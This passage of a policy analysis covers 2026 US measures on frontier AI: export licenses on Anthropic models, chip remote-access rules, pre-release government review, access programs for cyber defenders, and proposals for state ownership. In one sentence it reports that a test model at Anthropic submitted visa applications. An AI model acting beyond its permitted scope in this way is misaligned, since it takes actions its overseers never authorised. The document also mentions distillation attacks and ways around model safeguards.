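The government could point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from its models this way. A successful distiller does get something close to the technology. But an expert can also work backward from object code to source code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. Most customers also never try to copy the model.

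Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, and instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. On this theory, the government could restrict dangerous answers but would struggle to justify blocking a recipe or a summary of a lease. To block those too, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers, as the controlled items.

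The order fits the law best where it applies to Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights directly. But that restriction could have kept out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, and Lutnick dropped it for Mythos in his second letter.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a license by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for applying the provision to every foreigner. The letter did not name any military-intelligence use for the models.

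A worldwide ban reduces the risk that Chinese intelligence gets access, but it doesn't remove that risk, and it places a heavy burden on legitimate users. The government could defend the ban by arguing that Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to register under its own name and could get access through a customer in Canada. But Chinese intelligence could also use a willing American, whom the letter did not cover.

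Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This suits a worldwide order better than his first authority does, but the same section provides for an interagency process with public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. He explained that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review license applications. His answer holds for the regulation on military intelligence, which provides for such letters, but it does not show that Commerce may skip the steps in § 4817. Lutnick seems to have relied on the regulation to act quickly and on § 4817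 to act worldwide, and a judge might not have let him combine the two.

The control list was not an easy alternative. In January 2025, the Biden administration had added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to the list, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, and even an enforced control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could instead use a temporary category on its list to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a license.

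### Courts and free speech

Legion LegalTech, the company with Canadian developers, sued the government on June 23. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual challenges to federal agencies, so Legion argued instead that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the restriction a week later, so the case may well end without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

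*Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), an analysis by the defense market research firm Forecast International, warned against assuming that the government would lose. It noted that some lawyers had expected the supply-chain-risk designation to fail immediately in court, and that judges give the government latitude on national security. That caution applies more to the judgment that Fable was dangerous than to the meaning of "export", which judges can decide without second-guessing an intelligence assessment.

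Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from emergency economic sanctions. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which lacks that protection. The exemption for published software is not much help either, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable widely but had not published the model for others to copy and pass on.

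Customers could still argue under the First Amendment itself that they have a right to receive information and that the government may not require a license before a company answers their questions. Officials would reply that they were controlling a hacking ability, not anyone's ideas. That reply is weaker because the order also stopped Fable from explaining history or helping to edit a speech. But the encryption cases did not settle whether a model's answers are protected expression.

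Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, as it did over the designation. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to remove the company from the Pentagon. But retaliation would be harder to prove than it was in California, because Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the letter, and he did so after a warning from one of Anthropic's own partners and withdrew it within three weeks. Anthropic did not join Legion's suit, and it had little reason to while it was negotiating every day for the return of its models.

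### Chip licenses

A government may be able to control the chips needed to train and run a model even if it cannot easily control what the model's users do. The legal basis for controlling chips is stronger, because shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, it has also required a license to supply these chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if they take delivery elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.

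Until January 2026, the U.S. government normally refused licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China. It now considers each application individually, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must show, among other things, that the computing power they send will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States. They must also describe how the buyer will keep military users from connecting remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

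These rules mostly depended on who received the hardware. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy chips that a Chinese developer was barred from buying, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to that developer over the internet. In its May 31 guidance, BIS told genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

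### The remote-access rule of November 19

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. On Nvidia's published figures, about 760 H200 chips reach that limit, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

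Suppose a Japanese operator orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. If the seller knows of the plan, the seller needs a license. If the operator buys the chips for Japanese customers and finds the Chinese tenant a year later, the operator needs one, because export rules treat a change of use within a country as a transfer. The limit applies to linked data centers together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the operator cannot avoid the license requirement by dividing the chips among them. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store.

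A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

Unlike the June letter, the rule affects Chinese companies that want to train their own models. It also applies to chip sellers and data center operators worldwide.

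| | Letter of June 12 | Rule of November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Two Anthropic models, including remote use | Advanced chips for certain data centers and countries |
| Who must apply | Anthropic | Chip sellers and data center operators |
| Whose remote access it limits | Every foreign national's | Companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Procedure | Private letter | Published rule, with 60 days for comments |
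| Status in early December | Withdrawn | In force |

Under the rule's text, the license applies to the chips, and their remote use is a reason for requiring one. The rule doesn't make remote access itself an export, although some coverage describes it that way. BIS therefore doesn't need to prove that a Chinese programmer who sends a job to a server in Japan has received American technology, as it would have needed to prove about Fable's users.

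The agency's legal position is weaker for chips that operators installed before the rule. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the agency's statements about the legality of these older arrangements open to challenge. Operators may comply anyway, because one that loses access to the next generation of chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

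The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued this rule, but other parts of the government largely decided it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." In June, by contrast, Commerce acted against Anthropic without a formal review by other departments.

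Chips are easier to control than encryption software such as PGP was, because they come from a few factories and can't be copied over the internet. A model that stays on its developer's servers is also easier to control, since the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic could with Fable in an evening. Published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. Requiring an export license for an American model also achieves little if a foreign model can find the same flaws.

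SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published the first figures on the rule's effects. By December 5 it had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This shows that suppliers took the rule seriously, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers did less training, because a delayed contract can still go ahead under a license and a canceled one may move elsewhere.

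SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them for users from data centers abroad. That would make sense under the rule, because a company can split the work of answering users among small, unconnected sites more easily than it can split training. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have already reached China, where a limit on foreign data centers does not affect them.

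## Review before release and approval of who gets access

American law does not generally require a developer to show a new model to anyone before selling it in the country. Until the spring of 2026, developers decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could use it first. Then officials began to take part in both decisions, mostly by making requests.

### Developers choose the first users

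On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and repair flaws in their code before attackers had a similar tool, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

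By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had little time. But Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which utilities could repair their systems first, and those it left out had nowhere to appeal. Amazon, one of the first partners, is also an investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected the choice of partners, but outsiders had no way to check.

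OpenAI let defenders apply for access through Daybreak, a program that began in May with three levels of access. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's program but "still carefully gated". In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both individuals and organizations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements about their purpose.

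A customer's access tier greatly affects which requests a model will carry out. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as getting around a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. A customer with Red access therefore gets help that the model would otherwise be trained to refuse, so OpenAI relies much more on choosing the right customers.

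Developers can also withhold a model from everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted these steps.

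No law required the pauses, and Anthropic can end them at any time. They may change little if competitors don't pause too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases affects the public more directly because it keeps new abilities from both attackers and paying customers.

### The order of June 2, step by step

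The government was already testing models by agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Around the same time, the White House opposed an Anthropic plan to give dozens more companies access to Mythos. The Miami Herald reported that officials mainly feared the added cybersecurity risk. Anthropic went ahead with its June expansion after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the government.

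Officials disagreed about how formal the government's role should be. Some wanted to see new models first but not to block them, Axios reported in May. A draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed allowed 30 days.

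Suppose a developer has almost finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. Under the order, the developer can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials run classified tests of the model's cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

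If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organizations that may use a model before its general release. The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. A developer that follows the whole process could therefore wait much longer than a month to release its model to the public.

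The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a license, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require export licenses for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

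Lawyers at first emphasized how little the order required. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that participating developers would still decide when to release a model, though it expected some of the voluntary terms to appear in government contracts. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, noted that the order included no penalty for staying out, but that doing so might make it harder for a company to win government contracts.

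The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that review before release could leave gaps in protection if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find a danger. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give spies an attractive target.

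### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

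On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had thought it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this was the fastest way to a broad release. It objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because that would keep good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

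Both sides could cite OpenAI's own tests. On one measure of the ability to exploit flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found flaws and parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

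The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The review thus affected the product as well as its release date.

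When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse program called Gold Eagle. CNBC, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Gold Eagle would also have authority to decide which partners got access to new models (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval to add partners to Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official again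 said that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

It is unclear how far the government carried out this plan. In its August description of Daybreak, OpenAI said it controlled access through its own checks but did not mention government approval of applicants. OpenAI may have left such approval out, but a program open to individuals would be hard to run if officials had to approve every user. Officials could more plausibly approve a few large organizations before a model's release, as they did with GPT-5.6.

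On August 4, White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it, and many smaller developers did not know whether it would apply to them, according to Fortune (2026). Most of what is publicly known comes from people who described the meetings to Axios.

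The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own researchers, the review could also slow work on the next model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a model that a company uses only internally may never be reviewed.

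The framework excludes open-weight models, which is a serious gap because nobody can recall published weights. The government has a practical reason to exclude them, since it cannot make Chinese developers wait for a review, and if it delayed only American open models, users could switch to Chinese ones. But an American developer could avoid review by publishing its weights.

It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. If they do not, an allied government that runs the same software as an American agency would learn of a flaw later than the agency, unless Washington or the developer chose to tell it.

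### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

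Five days later, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. The group adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

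Its leaders were less restrained toward the companies, warning that "delayed notification" of incidents and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Their first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards.

An early warning system could help the government and other developers respond to a problem quickly. But Anthropic now has to report its failures to Michael, who also wrote the memorandum that called the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. A developer that expects officials to use a report against it will be tempted to report less. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect pilots' confidential safety reports.

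### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that the separate steps amount to licensing, because the administration sets the standards and decides who gets early access to a model and when the public may have it. It regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also argues that the secrecy makes abuse easier. For example, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's, or delay a company's model while a favored competitor released its own.

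The White House is right about the formal law. A licensing requirement makes it illegal to act without permission, but no statute or rule barred OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to every American on June 26. The order contains no penalty, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI had begun working with officials before Commerce acted against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

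But a request is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it. In David Sacks's account of Fable, the export order followed a refusal, which suggests that companies cannot. That dispute was about a particular weakness in a model already on sale, so it does not prove that Commerce would punish a company just for skipping the review. However, Kessler's later remark about his agency's "tools" hinted that it might.

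Officials also acted as if their approval mattered. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, according to a source quoted by Axios. The government approved the model's first customers. If VandeHei is right that the administration has since rejected unreleased models, the statement that decisions rest entirely with the companies is no longer true, and it may never have been.

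The arrangement therefore works much like a license for closed models with strong hacking ability, but not for open-weight models or models well below the frontier. A developer with a covered model may even be worse off than under a licensing law, because it has no published standard to meet, no final deadline and no formal refusal to challenge in court. But it also has an advantage that a licensing law would remove. If it refuses to go along with the government, Commerce would have to defend an export order whose legal basis is doubtful.

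The length of a review matters more in AI than in most licensed industries. If the best open-weight models are about 93 days behind the best closed ones, as Raschka calculated for early December, a 30-day review uses up about a third of the lead. That may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but otherwise the review mostly delays paying customers.

### Licenses for satellite images

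Congress faced a similar problem when private companies wanted to sell detailed satellite images, which would help farmers, map makers and journalists, but also armies. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, these companies must get a license from the Commerce Department. President Clinton's 1994 policy added "shutter control", which lets the government order a licensee to stop collecting or selling images of an area when national security or foreign policy requires it.

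The government could have used this power in October 2001, when it began bombing Afghanistan. An American company, Space Imaging, operated Ikonos, the only satellite then providing commercial images sharp enough to show objects about a meter across. Instead of issuing an order, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the satellite's images of the war zone for about $1.9 million a month. News organizations could not buy them, and critics called the deal "checkbook shutter control". The agency let the deal lapse after about two months.

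The purchase gave the Pentagon pictures it could use and kept them from others. It also avoided a lawsuit in which news organizations would probably have called shutter control a prior restraint. Space Imaging had no reason to complain, since it was paid for pictures it could not sell elsewhere.

Buying exclusive use of a frontier model would be much harder. In 2001 the Pentagon had to deal with only one seller and cover one small area, while several companies now sell comparable models to customers everywhere. At Anthropic's current revenue, even a few weeks of exclusive use of its best model could cost far more than the Pentagon paid for the images. Buying early access for a limited group of defenders is more realistic, and Anthropic has provided some of that access for free.

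The licensing law is a more useful precedent for the review itself.

| | Satellite imaging license | Review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Executive order and requests |
| Standards | Published rules | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| Time limit | 120 days to decide or explain what is outstanding | Up to 30 days for government access, with no limit on the partner stage |
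| Challenge to a refusal | Hearing, then the courts | No set procedure |
| Products already available elsewhere | Fewer restrictions | No known rule |

The last row dates from 2020, when Commerce rewrote its satellite rules. A company whose images are no better than those on sale from foreign or unlicensed sources now faces only minimal conditions, because restricting it would hurt the company without hiding anything. A comparable rule for AI would have required Commerce to consider Anthropic's finding that other companies' models could identify the same flaws as Fable.

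Even a good licensing law would suit frontier models less well than satellites. A satellite operator can tolerate a four-month wait because it applies before building or launching an expensive satellite that it will use for years. A frontier model may be out of date a few months after its release. Officials can also predict from a camera's design how sharp its pictures will be, but they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

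### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the requests with a law. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. In August it described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

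In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment. A company that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The largest developers could afford that, at least for a while, since Anthropic alone earns more than $200 million a day.

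Two other proposals are less direct alternatives. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations before deployment but mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Service also describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with provisions on transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Congress has enacted none of these measures.

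### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

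The plaintiffs first have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it too.

Winning will be harder. Executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies know of a danger, but the same executives say that their precautions reduce it and that stopping would leave frontier AI to less careful competitors. California judges may also decline such cases when a decision would require them to set complex economic policy, as deciding whether to halt frontier AI clearly would. An injunction would not bind Chinese developers, but it would stop the defendants from training more advanced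 models, which neither the June order nor Commerce's export letter was meant to do.

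## State ownership: the atomic energy model and proposals for AI

Export orders, priority contracts and release reviews all leave a model with the company that trained it. Nationalization goes further by transferring a private company or its assets to state ownership. The United States never nationalized a private nuclear industry, though people who propose nationalizing AI often cite the atomic bomb, because the Army had built the plants with public money during World War II. In 1945 Congress had to decide who would run them in peacetime and whether to allow private ownership.

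### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3, 1945. It proposed a part-time commission of nine and an administrator to run daily operations, and serving military officers could hold any of these posts. The bill set long prison terms for breaking its security rules. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, at first allowed only one day of hearings.

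Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the bill, although Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, initially backed it. The objectors feared that military officers would run peacetime research like the wartime laboratories, where each group knew little about the others' work. They formed associations and lobbied in Washington. President Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for full-time civilian commissioners.

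McMahon had to compromise after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. Senators tightened the secrecy rules and added a Military Liaison Committee, which could follow the commission's work on weapons and take objections to the president through the service secretaries. Truman signed the amended bill on August 1.

### From public monopoly to private licenses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Anyone else who held such material had to surrender it in exchange for compensation. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to sell the ore. Inventors could not patent methods useful only for making fissionable material or weapons. James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who had worked on the bill,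 later called the result an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy.

Private contractors did most of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. When the commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The government owned the sites and paid the costs, while the contractors hired the staff, so most of the scientists never became civil servants.

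President Eisenhower wanted American companies to build power reactors and sell them abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies patent civilian inventions and own reactors under a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission could not license a company that foreigners owned, controlled or dominated. The government kept ownership of the weapons and, until 1964, of the nuclear fuel, which reactor owners had to lease.

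Investors remained cautious because no insurer would cover a major accident in full. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and agreed to pay $500 million of that, so the public carried much of the risk even under private ownership.

The nuclear case involved three questions that are easy to confuse: who owns the technology, who commands it and what stays secret. The fight of 1945–46 was mainly about command, since both bills provided for public ownership. In 1954 Congress changed who could own reactors but kept the civilian commission.

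| | Ownership | Command | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson bill | Public | Commission and administrator, with posts open to officers | Set by the commission, with heavy penalties |
| 1946 Act | Public | Civilian commission, with a military liaison committee | Restricted data |
| 1954 Act | Private reactors under license, public weapons and fuel | The same commission | Restricted data, with access for cleared companies |
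| Frontier AI in 2026 | Private | Developers, with growing influence from officials | Company secrets, plus classified work |

Control of the weapons could also shift without a change in ownership. Truman refused in 1948 to give the military custody of finished bombs, but he began transferring some in 1951, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

### Minority stakes

The mildest form of state ownership would give the government a small share of each company. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that OpenAI's Sam Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. By June 2026, senior officials were discussing voluntary transfers of shares, whose returns would fund public purposes such as payments to households.

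In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the U.S. government a 5 percent stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks.

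In an interview with TIME on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalizing the frontier developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He cited the government's 10 percent stake in Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion.

The Intel deal is a poor model for government control of AI developers. In August 2025 the US government received shares in the chipmaker, mostly in return for grants it had already promised, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had taken a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no claim on ordinary profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A government that wants a say in when a developer releases a model would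 need something like the US Steel arrangement.

The government also has no comparable grants to exchange for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. In June, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such stakes existed. Even if a company donated its shares, Congress would have to authorize any payments to households. Officials also had not agreed on what to do with the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like Norway's, while Treasury Secretary Bessent preferred to put the shares toward Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children.

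Critics disagree about who would be exploiting whom. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the 5 percent as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suspect that the companies are getting the better deal. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they argue that developers expect to recover more than they give up, through policies that protect the government's investment. They would rather tax the industry's energy use and build public AI models.

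The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict. Officials who review an AI model before its release would face a similar conflict if a delay lowered the value of a public fund.

### Senator Sanders's half

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations, so that the public would get half of the AI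 business.

The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is enough for those payments, but the estimate depends on including companies whose main business isn't AI. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI together would be worth about $1.1 trillion, even at Anthropic's November price. The office also says that the companies would bear any losses if their value fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund and its payments would shrink.

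Unlike the Intel stake, this one would bring real control. The commission would have half the votes, so it could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other vote to pass a policy of its own. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

It would also face a serious constitutional challenge. The government owes compensation when it takes property but not when it collects a tax, and opponents would say this tax is really a taking. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding how far Congress may tax what people own rather than what they earn.

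### Control without a purchase

A government can direct a company without owning any of it. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, used the term "soft nationalization" to describe the state gradually gaining more control over AI developers through many separate policies. Much of what the US government did in 2026 fits this description, including its approval of GPT-5.6's first customers and the promises the Commerce Department obtained from Anthropic about future models.

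*What AI nationalization could really look like* describes regulation as easier and cheaper for Washington than taking over a company, and quotes an expert who thinks it is much more likely. Regulation costs the government little because courts seldom order compensation unless it destroys nearly all of a property's value, and because shareholders keep financing the research. However, officials can influence a model's release without taking public responsibility for it, whereas the commissioners under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 answered to a joint committee of Congress for what they owned.

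### One national project

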